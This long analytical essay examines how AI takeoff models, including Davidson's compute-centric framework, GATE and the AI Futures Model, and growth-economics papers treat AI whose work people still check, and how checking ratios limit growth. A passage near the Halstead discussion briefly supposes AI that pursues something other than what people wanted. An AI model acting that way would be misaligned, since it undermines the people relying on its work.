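Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive using takeoff models, which simulate how AI goes from doing a small share of the economy's work to doing all of it. In these models, AI helps build better AI, so they need a rule for how much it contributes before it can work alone. A model that ignored AI whose work people still check would predict both AGI and its economic effects too late.

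### What Davidson's model measures

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

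Davidson admits his 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought a few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could account for 5 percent, and that AI might already be transforming the economy at 50 percent. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to labor, so AI that took over 20 percent of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020. If 3 percent of all earnings paid for time spent writing emails, that task counts as 3 percent of the total.

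"Readily" adds two conditions. Organizations must be able to profitably do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI can do the task, and they must be able to finish this work within a year if they make it a priority. If organizations would need three years to reorganize, the task doesn't count yet, however capable the AI is.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* also distinguishes between performing a task and fully automating it. A task is fully automated only if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, a system that writes excellent emails but can produce only a million a day has not automated email. In the model, computing power rarely limits automation. Neither milestone requires any firm to use the AI. The model assumes that firms deploy it without delay, so output rises as AI becomes able to take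 over tasks. In reality, AI could pass 20 percent before output changes much.

### A legal memo, counted by subtask and by whole job

The percentage also depends on how finely one divides the work. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines tasks in a footnote as the lowest-level subtasks, so the model never has to represent a task that AI can only partly do. Davidson's example of a larger task is giving a presentation, which includes learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for errors and delivering the talk. Checking is therefore a task with its own weight, and AI can take over the writing while a person still checks.

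Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a memo, six drafting and four checking. If AI can readily draft the memo but can't check it, 60 percent of the work is automated when we count by subtask, but none is when we count by whole job, because every memo still needs a lawyer.

This choice can change the date of the 20 percent threshold by years. Imagine that all cognitive work divides like the memo. From the start of 2025, AI learns to draft in jobs that account for another 10 percent of earnings each year, and in each job it learns to check five years after it learns to draft. The two ways of counting then give these dates:

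| | By subtask | By whole job |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20 percent | Spring 2028 | Start of 2032 |
| AI could automate 100 percent | Start of 2040 | Start of 2040 |
| Length of takeoff | Nearly 12 years | 8 years |

In this example, which uses invented dates, both counts end at the same time because both endpoints require AI to do everything. Counting whole jobs rather than subtasks delays the start by almost four years and makes takeoff look about a third shorter. In 2032, when the whole-job count reaches 20 percent, the subtask count is already at 50 percent. A shorter lag between drafting and checking would bring the two counts closer together. Davidson's method still addresses much of the criticism of the autonomy milestone, since it counts AI's contribution to a job long before AI can do the whole job.

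Davidson's conditions for "readily" partly offset this. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the same research, he argues that it is hard to automate part of a job because its tasks are interconnected and firms expect one person with full context to do them all. Firms usually need decades to reorganize around a new technology. If a law firm can't separate drafting from the rest of a lawyer's work within a year, then under those conditions AI can't "readily" draft the memo, and the subtask count falls to zero too.

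Davidson illustrates the problem with an economy of 100 subtasks. Each job needs 90 of them, and a firm can hand over part of a job only when AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the subtasks in random order, firms typically can't start until it can do about 89 of the 100, and by then it is close to doing whole jobs. AI that people check would then matter only briefly. Software doesn't seem to work this way, since software firms gave AI much of the coding while people kept reviewing it. But those firms have had trouble turning the extra code into finished products, so Davidson may be right that partial automation is hard to profit from.

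The profitability condition also takes checking time into account, but only as a yes-or-no test. Suppose the lawyer needs seven hours to check an AI draft, instead of the usual four, because every citation might be invented. That is still less than the ten hours the memo takes without AI, so using AI is still profitable. If checking took eleven hours, it wouldn't be, and drafting presumably wouldn't count as something AI can readily do. Once drafting passes the test, it counts in full, so the memo is 60 percent automated whether checking takes four hours or nine.

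### How partly automated work speeds progress

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the amount of software research done in a year is:

research effort = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute available for AI to do research, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so halving the calculations an algorithm needs doubles effective compute. The total depends only on people when f is zero and only on AI when f is one. In between, adding researchers or effective compute raises the total.

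AI therefore speeds progress as soon as it can do any of the tasks. The growth it adds to research effort is f, the share of tasks it can do, times the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson assumes that effective compute grows at about 100 percent a year, and that spending on human research will grow at about 25 percent once investors take notice. At those rates, AI adds as much growth as people do when it can do a quarter of the tasks. He thinks the share needed is somewhat higher, perhaps 35 percent, because the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest.

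The full model allows for such bottlenecks. If AI takes over half the tasks and produces at least as much as people did on them, people can spend all their time on the other half, and output doubles. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the minimum gain is therefore a factor of 1/(1 − f). With unlimited AI labor, Davidson's best guess for the maximum gain is the cube of that factor, or eightfold when AI does half the tasks.

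Amdahl's law, by contrast, gives a maximum of 1/(1 − f). Davidson's model allows a higher maximum because plentiful output on automated tasks partly makes up for scarce output on the others. That is hard to believe when the scarce task is checking, since a lawyer who can check two memos a day gains nothing from a thousand more drafts. With half the tasks automated, the model's maximum would fall from 8 to about 2.5 if it used Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how well extra code substitutes for human effort in software.

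Partial automation also speeds progress by increasing investment. In the model, investors spend more on research, chips and training once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of the economy's tasks. Automation also raises world output, and some of the extra output funds larger training runs.

Davidson expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 by the time it could automate 20 percent of tasks across the economy. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, so that AI could already do 40 percent of it, the factor would be about 1.8. In simulations with his best-guess settings, AI's contribution shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5.

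### The 2023 results and what has happened since

Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He relied on indirect evidence, including how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 and how human abilities compare with those of chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third as large.

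He then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. Among runs that reached that point before 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years; a tenth of these takeoffs lasted less than ten months, and a tenth more than 12 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a shorter guide to the mathematics, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from different runs.

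Davidson's median was ten years sooner than that of an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which did not include this feedback from AI to research. He attributed about six of those years to the help that AI gives before it reaches AGI. A model that excluded AI's contribution until AI was autonomous would therefore have given a noticeably later date.

The 2043 median is now mainly of historical interest. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update changes only the model's inputs, so it can't show whether Davidson treated partial automation correctly.

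### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI, the institute that doubted job benchmarks, later built GATE, a model that AI Futures Project says resembles Davidson's. GATE uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. It also divides AI research into tasks and forecasts the gap between automating 20 percent of them and automating all of them. With median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

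The AI Futures Model's main early milestone is the automated coder, which the December 2025 version defines as AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The model originally dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons for coding. The later milestones are AI that chooses research directions as well as the best human researcher, and then AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

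By April 2026, the definition of an automated coder had changed. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a company that has one would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Taken literally, this doesn't require AI to work unchecked. If AI wrote thirty times as much code as a company's engineers, but with more bugs, the company might keep the AI and have its researchers check the results. In the model itself, however, the milestone is the point at which AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks.

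Kokotajlo's reliability threshold also leaves room for checking. In April he thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year at 80 percent success; before he saw Claude Opus 4.6, he had thought it would need three years. An AI at the one-year level would fail at 20 percent of year-long projects, and a person or another AI would have to identify the failures.

The model also estimates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. In an update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project began to use uplift to forecast the automated coder. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. These are his median estimates. They imply that the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes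 a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

On this path, engineers are three times as fast after five months, five times as fast after ten and nine times as fast after fifteen, so AI multiplies people's work long before it can replace them. In the full model, a formula combines human and AI coding into one quantity, "aggregate coding labor", which feeds into research alongside computing power for experiments. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters fit the formula to their estimate of today's uplift.

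Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. METR's troubled second experiment gave a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, but they may well overestimate how much their own AI tool helps them. If today's uplift were 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other numbers were right, the milestone would arrive in about 33 months instead of 21.

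All three models therefore let AI speed progress before it can work alone, though by different rules:

| Model | Milestone | What determines the earlier speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks | The share of subtasks AI does and the effective compute for running it |
| GATE | AGI | The share of research tasks AI does, with computing power for AI workers and for experiments |
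| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | The combined coding labor of people and AI, fitted to estimates of today's uplift |

The speedup a model allows from AI before full coding automation can affect its forecast more than new evidence about AI does. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, in large part because it allowed for less of this speedup. New evidence then moved the dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The next update made both slightly earlier. These forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any deliberate slowdown.

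### Do the models put transformation too late?

The criticism that takeoff models misdate economic transformation is mostly unfair. In Davidson's simulations, the economy is growing explosively before AI can do every cognitive task. Five years before that point, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years, or growth of almost 9 percent a year. Two years before, it is 2.4 years, or about 33 percent a year. If economic transformation means growth of 20 or 30 percent, it comes before full automation in this model, so it is a mistake to quote only the 2043 date for full automation as the forecast for transformation.

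Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. But even if AI reliably did what people intended, he expected firms and governments to take about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of tasks to over 95 percent. He expected workers to resist, and people to be slow to hand over decisions even to AI that seemed safe. The model also lets researchers move instantly to new work when AI takes over their old tasks.

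Davidson's summary lists these delays among its limitations, but not the hours people spend checking AI's work. He mentions verification elsewhere, as a reason AI will be better placed to do some tasks than others. His weights also date from 2020, when hardly anyone was paid to review AI drafts. The model can capture some of this new work indirectly, because the tasks AI can't do become more important as everything else gets cheaper.

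A small change to the formula for the minimum gain shows when checking matters. Suppose every hour of human-equivalent work by AI requires v hours of checking, on top of the checking people already did. The human time left is then (1 − f) + v × f, and the gain is one divided by that. The table compares no extra checking with the ratio of about 0.02 for the Bun port and 0.27 for GPT-5 on GDPval:

| Share of tasks AI does | No extra checking | v = 0.02 | v = 0.27 |
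|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.24× | 1.17× |
| 50% | 2.0× | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 75% | 4.0× | 3.8× | 2.2× |
| 90% | 10× | 8.5× | 2.9× |

At the start of takeoff, even fairly slow checking makes little difference. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the same checking cuts a tenfold gain to less than threefold. Leaving out the time spent on checking therefore makes a model's forecast dates too early, particularly in the years just before full automation. Critics of the autonomy milestone allege the opposite. At 100 percent the error disappears by definition, because AI can then do the checking too. The size of the error depends on whether AI learns to check its work early or late, and Davidson's model treats checking as one subtask among many.

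Coding uplift accounts for human checking better, at least for now. If an engineer who reads and corrects the AI's code finishes work twice as fast, the estimate already includes the time spent checking. A survey may still miss some of that time, because a colleague of the engineer who saves time often has to review the extra code.

It is harder to tell whether the trend can continue. An uplift of 20 leaves people three minutes for work that used to take an hour, so even if they only checked, the checking ratio could not exceed 0.05. The Bun port stayed within that limit with the help of a million automated assertions, but the ratio for GPT-5's work on GDPval was five times the limit.

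Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at AI Futures Project, thinks "epistemics and alignment" could plausibly become the bottleneck for the automated coder. Roughly, this means AI might write excellent code but still judge its own work badly or pursue something other than what people wanted. He notes that these faults already reduce uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, he expects growth in uplift to slow, and the automated coder would arrive later than the model predicts.

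## Growth models, and why explosive growth needs labor that scales with compute

Takeoff models predict explosive growth based on an argument about labor from ordinary growth economics. An economy needs both labor and capital, such as machines and buildings. It can turn some of its output into more capital, but it can't quickly turn output into more people. If AI can do people's work, the economy can also add labor by buying compute. But the extra AI adds labor only if it doesn't need extra people to check it.

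### Labor that output can buy

Economists often describe output with an equation like this:

output = productivity × labor^0.7 × capital^0.3

Doubling capital while labor stays the same raises output by only 23 percent. Doubling it again raises output by another 23 percent but takes twice as much new capital. A country that only adds machines therefore gets less and less growth from them. Rich countries have kept growing mainly by finding better ways to use the capital and labor they have.

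Let labor be the sum of people and AI workers. Doubling both labor and capital doubles output. Suppose nearly all labor is AI, and the economy invests enough in one year to increase its AI workers and its capital by 10 percent each. Output is then 10 percent higher, so the same share of output buys another 10 percent of each the next year. Growth continues at 10 percent even if nobody invents anything.

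The speed of this loop depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a guess at how much computing a human brain does. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, which is normal for a Western country, would grow by about 30 percent a year. Their equations give about 18 percent at $30,000 and 6 percent at $150,000, the cost if the brain does ten times as much computing as they guessed. These figures ignore wear and tear. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest two fifths of its output to grow by 30 percent at $15,000 per worker. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of an AI worker, and robots for physical work would add to it.

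AI that does research speeds up the loop further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. At that rate, if labor, capital and research all double, output grows to 2.5 times its previous level. The extra output funds the next doubling sooner, so growth keeps accelerating. This would happen even if doubling labor and capital raised output by only a little more than 60 percent, rather than doubling it.

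Something similar happened before about 1900, when more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up over the centuries. Then birth rates fell as countries got richer, and extra output stopped producing extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to explain why electricity and computers didn't raise the growth rate. Both were very useful, but neither made it possible to turn extra output into more labor.

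### What checking does to the loop

Suppose each hour of AI work needs v hours of human review, where v is the checking ratio, and nobody can use the work without it. If people have H hours available and spend all of them reviewing, then:

usable AI labor = H / v

With v at 0.2, one hour of review covers five hours of AI work, so usable AI labor can't exceed five times H. Once usable AI labor reaches that limit, firms can still spend output on more compute, but this adds no usable labor because nobody has time to review the extra drafts.

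If the economy reached this cap over ten years, the amount of such work would grow by about 17 percent a year, which is close to explosive growth. In the eleventh year growth would fall back, because any further rise would have to come from more people or from the usual improvements in technology. The cap varies a good deal with the checking ratio:

| Checking ratio (v) | Cap on usable AI labor | Yearly growth if reached over ten years |
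|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × H | 7% |
| 0.27, as for GPT-5 on GDPval | 3.7 × H | 14% |
| 0.2 | 5 × H | 17% |
| 0.02, as for the Bun port | 50 × H | 48% |

Growth can last longer if v keeps falling. If v halves every two years, the cap rises by about 41 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent a year requires v to fall by about 23 percent a year, which would take it from GDPval's 0.27 to the Bun port's 0.02 in ten years. Checked AI could therefore produce a decade of explosive growth, with people still reviewing all of its work, if ordinary office work became as easy to check as a program with a million automated assertions.

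This illustration covers only work that AI can do, so it doesn't apply to nursing or construction. It assumes that capital grows along with AI labor. If capital didn't grow at all, five times the labor would raise output only about threefold. It also assumes that firms don't skip the checks. If they did, measured output could exceed the cap. Sampling would lower v, but harder work and slow feedback could keep it high.

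Even with these gaps, the illustration suggests that growth depends mainly on how quickly v falls, since the current level of v determines only the size of a one-off gain.

### Which work growth depends on

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) removes the cap by assumption. He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with compute and no human input or guidance, so v is zero. His model therefore describes an economy that has already passed the autonomy milestone.

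Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, moving goods, doing science and making decisions. Output can grow without limit while the amount of supplementary work stays the same. He thinks hospitality, crafts and even judging court cases may be supplementary, but accepts that the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

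In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it and keep some supplementary work for themselves. Output approaches:

output = A × (compute + human skill measured in compute) + people's supplementary work

A is the amount of output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, a shortage of people limits what compute can achieve. After AGI, total output is the sum of what compute and people each produce. If compute produces 900 units and people produce 100, doubling compute raises output from 1,000 to 1,900, and doubling it again raises output to 3,700. Output is then linear in compute, and in the long run it grows at the same rate as compute.

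If AI also does the science, output grows faster than compute. With compute growing by 20 percent a year and ideas getting harder to find at roughly the rate Erdil and Besiroglu use, output would grow by about 27 percent. Restrepo still finds no singularity (growth that accelerates until output becomes infinite), largely because he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. Erdil and Besiroglu let output pay for compute, so a richer economy builds it faster. Restrepo's assumption may be more realistic if power stations and chip factories take years to build regardless of funding.

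The two papers also give very different estimates of how much labor existing computers could supply. Restrepo's figures imply that all the world's computers together match at most 100,000 human brains, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the limit at about 100 million. The number of calculations a brain performs is a poor predictor of what an AI worker will cost, but the accumulation argument depends on some such estimate.

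Restrepo's distinction helps show when human checking would limit growth. If people had to approve every decision about running the power grid, their approval would be bottleneck work, and output could no longer grow in line with compute. A rule that engineers must sign off every step in building a power station could also slow growth greatly. But a society could require human judges to approve court judgments with little effect on growth.

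### How far automation has to go

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that AI takes over harder ones as technology improves. Like Davidson, they break jobs into very small tasks, and evaluating an AI's answer is one of them. They simulate four scenarios:

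| Scenario | What AI takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, 1 percent of the tasks that only people can do | Output grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Long-run growth of 18 percent a year, after a fall in wages |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off earlier, and wages collapse after about 3 years |
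| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest very slowly | Wages collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on the assumption that each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output per year. Subtracting 0.10 for wear and tear and 0.04 for people's impatience leaves 0.36, and dividing by 2, which reflects how much people want to smooth their spending over time, gives 0.18. If capital produced 0.3 units instead, long-run growth would be 8 percent. The model shows how full automation lets growth depend on capital alone, but it can't establish how fast that growth would be.

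Korinek and Suh also find that labor stops being scarce before AI can do everything. With 10 units of capital per unit of labor, this happens once machines can do 10 of every 11 tasks. Automating the remaining tasks then adds nothing to output until there is more capital. But at 100 units of capital per unit of labor, machines have to do 100 of every 101 tasks to keep labor from becoming scarce again. In this model, fast growth doesn't require full autonomy at any point, but it requires people's share of tasks to keep shrinking. If checking stayed at a fixed share of tasks, it would eventually hold growth back.

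Other inputs can also limit growth. If capital starts equal to labor and can't grow, full automation only doubles output. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, output eventually stops growing unless technology improves.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect that tasks which still need people will slow growth for decades. They call these tasks weak links because the scarcest task limits output, just as the weakest link limits a chain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes for example that computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

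The size of the effect depends on how well tasks substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and the elasticity is σ, output would rise by a factor of:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

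Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. All cognitive work accounts for about a third. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by just under a fifth at the paper's preferred elasticity of substitution, by half at an elasticity of 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.

These gains are surprisingly small partly because the calculation holds all other work constant, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent. Like Amdahl's law, this estimate is too optimistic, because many lawyers, for example, would be less productive as electricians.

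Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades based on the history of automation. They estimate that the share of tasks done by people has fallen by a little under 2 percent a year in the private sector since 1950, and by about 4 percent a year in the computer industry since 1987. They got these rates by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic".

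If AI continues the general pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

Both simulations are preliminary, and their numbers have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from an earlier version, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as the fastest case. Its writer expects at least 30 percent by then, because they think automation will come sooner than Jones is willing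 to imagine.

In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Jones and Tonetti, as long as people's work remains scarce and capital keeps up, growth from automation is roughly the rate at which people's share of tasks falls, divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If that share falls 1 percent a year and σ is 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, growth of 30 percent a year would require people's share to fall by about 17 percent a year, ten times as fast as it has since 1950. The H/v illustration is the special case in which the elasticity is zero and checking is the only work left for people.

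AI's abilities are improving much faster than 2 percent a year, with METR's time horizons doubling within months. But a longer time horizon doesn't lower people's share of the work if they still review everything the AI produces. Jones and Tonetti may be too cautious in using the past as a guide, but their critics need evidence that people are dropping out of tasks about ten times as fast as before.

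### If AI did only remote work

AI may learn to do computer work long before robots can do physical work. Epoch AI estimated what would happen to American GDP if AI took over only the tasks that people can do from home. It had GPT-4o classify the tasks in an official database of occupations and found that 34 percent could be done remotely. But the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations, so people would still have tasks to do in most jobs.

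Epoch AI's writer then assumed that AI would multiply remote labor by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced workers would move to other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double, which over ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. At an elasticity of 10, which the writer finds more plausible, GDP would grow more than tenfold, or more than 25 percent a year over the same period. The lower estimate is quite close to Jones and Tonetti's 50 percent gain at the same elasticity, and most of the difference comes from letting displaced workers do other work.

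The main evidence for a high elasticity is that American GDP fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers moved to working from home. This evidence is weak because it shows that many people could do their usual jobs from elsewhere, but not that a hundred times as many analysts could make up for a shortage of builders. The writer acknowledges that much of the work may have been suitable for remote work all along, and thinks automation would have a very large effect in that case too.

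The estimate also assumes that AI can replace remote workers without any review. If each hour of AI work needed 0.2 hours of review, and all the former remote workers became reviewers, remote labor would rise only fivefold. Putting that into the same equation gives much smaller gains:

| Elasticity | GDP if AI needs no review | GDP if v is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2× | 1.4× |
| 10 | More than 10× | 2.3× |

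Review lowers output the most in the optimistic case, because a high elasticity makes a huge amount of remote labor very valuable. At an elasticity of 0.5, other work would limit output even without review. So people who expect weak links to matter little should worry more about the checking ratio than people who expect them to matter a lot.

Physical capital may also limit the gain. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson finds that unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed the same. A house still needs materials and machinery, no matter how much thought goes into its design. He therefore expects that going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

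If output rises fourfold over ten years, it grows by about 15 percent a year and then slows. But a large supply of AI labor would probably help people build more capital and develop better technology, and Davidson's full model allows for both. The fourfold limit mainly describes how much AI could raise output with existing factories and laboratories. It also suggests that Epoch AI's tenfold gain would require a lot of new capital, which Epoch's equation leaves out.

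### Human supervision as a reason to expect less

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth. One is that AI may be too unreliable to work without people. They treat the need for supervision as a set of tasks that AI can't do and assume unlimited AI labor for everything else. Output then rises a hundredfold if people still have to do a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, but only eightfold if people have to do a quarter and the elasticity is a third. They accept that supervision could prevent explosive growth in the second case, but they think it unlikely.

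They may be too confident about this. Their range of elasticities, 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how well capital replaces labor in the American economy, and more drafts may be a much worse substitute for checking than machines are for workers. With a tenth of tasks left to people, the elasticity of 0.25 from software gives a gain of about 21-fold instead of a hundredfold. If every hour of AI work needs a fixed amount of review, the gain is only tenfold. Even a tenfold rise within ten years, though, would count as economic transformation by almost any definition.

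Another objection is that governments may require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for several decades, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to relax them. They compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. After considering all nine objections, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the economy's tasks. They call a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low.

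Even a large gain in output need not mean explosive growth if it arrives slowly. An eightfold rise is growth of about 23 percent a year if it takes ten years, but only about 7 percent a year if it takes thirty.

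## Electric motors, computers and the delay before new technology pays

Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machines in about 1883, but output per hour in American factories didn't rise quickly until the 1920s. Economists who doubt that AI will change the economy soon often point to this delay. Others reply that AI able to work on its own would avoid the delay, because firms could take it on much as they hire people.

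### How factories electrified

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room of machines. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when another arrangement would have suited the work better.

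The first motors changed none of this. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the slow spread of these motors famous. The table combines his figure for 1899 with later ones from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, and with a productivity index from Devine's article:

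| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour in manufacturing (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 220 |

Factory output per hour of work grew by about 1.2 percent a year while electric motors' share of factory power was rising to half, and by about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. Factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work.

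David and Wright attribute the slow start mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Electricity also had to get cheaper. In the 1890s it cost more than power from large steam engines, and its real price fell substantially only from about 1914, when big regional power stations took over from small generators. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories with a separate motor on each machine. These factories could be single-story, with light walls, because nothing heavy hung from the ceiling. Firms could arrange machines in the order they were used, and a change in one department no longer shut down the rest.

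Electricity was not the only cause of the faster productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and over the decade to the early 1920s industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent more than prices in general. Firms became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the causes were probably general rather than a series of lucky inventions.

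Even this surge was modest compared with AI forecasts. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labor and capital, rose 76 percent in manufacturing over the decade but only 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. Electrification is therefore a precedent for a long delay, but not for growth of 20 or 30 percent a year.

### What statistics miss while firms reorganize

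David had computers in mind. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David observed that people could have said the same of electric generators in 1900. In an earlier paper, David (1989) also warned that the analogy has many limitations if taken literally. For example, an office has no shafts to tear out. It has software, contracts and habits that suit the old way of working, but these are usually quicker to replace than a building.

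National accounts record such reorganization poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the effects of a new technology that requires firms to invest in things statisticians mostly don't count, such as better processes.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces one unit a year. It adopts a new technology, and ten employees spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Statisticians see output fall to 90 units and productivity fall by 10 percent, though the ten employees have made something valuable. A few years later, the new methods let the same 100 people produce 130 units. Measured productivity has risen 44 percent from its low point, but the firm is only 30 percent better off than when it began. Official figures are too low at first and too high later, and a graph of them dips before it climbs, roughly like a J.

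When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for uncounted investments connected with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. If that gap built up over thirty years, official statistics understated growth by about half a percentage point a year. An error of that size is enough to make a useful technology look disappointing, but far too small to hide explosive growth. AI may require more uncounted investment than computers did, but it would have to require far more to hide growth that fast.

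Some of the time people spend checking AI is an investment of this kind. If a software team spends a month writing automated tests, it can check all its later work faster. But a lawyer who looks up every citation in this week's memo has to do the same for next week's. Measured productivity should dip and then recover if firms put most of their checking hours into tests and into learning where AI fails, but there is no reason to expect a recovery if those hours mostly go into rereading drafts.

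### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

Aschenbrenner predicted a jump in value, which he compared to a sonic boom, when the drop-in remote worker arrives. His prediction depends partly on earlier models needing "tons of schlep", meaning tedious effort, to fit into firms. He thought it plausible that this effort would take longer than the technical work of making models autonomous, in which case firms would still be struggling to use the older models when a much easier one arrived.

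If fitting today's AI into office work took ten years at a steady pace, and a drop-in worker arrived after four, firms would by then have 40 percent of the gains available from today's AI. The drop-in worker would quickly bring the other 60 percent, plus any gains from work that today's AI can't do.

But the motors in the Taftville basement were also drop-in replacements. They were easy to install because the rest of the mill stayed the same, and they achieved little for the same reason. An agent that takes over an employee's tasks one for one also leaves the rest of the firm unchanged.

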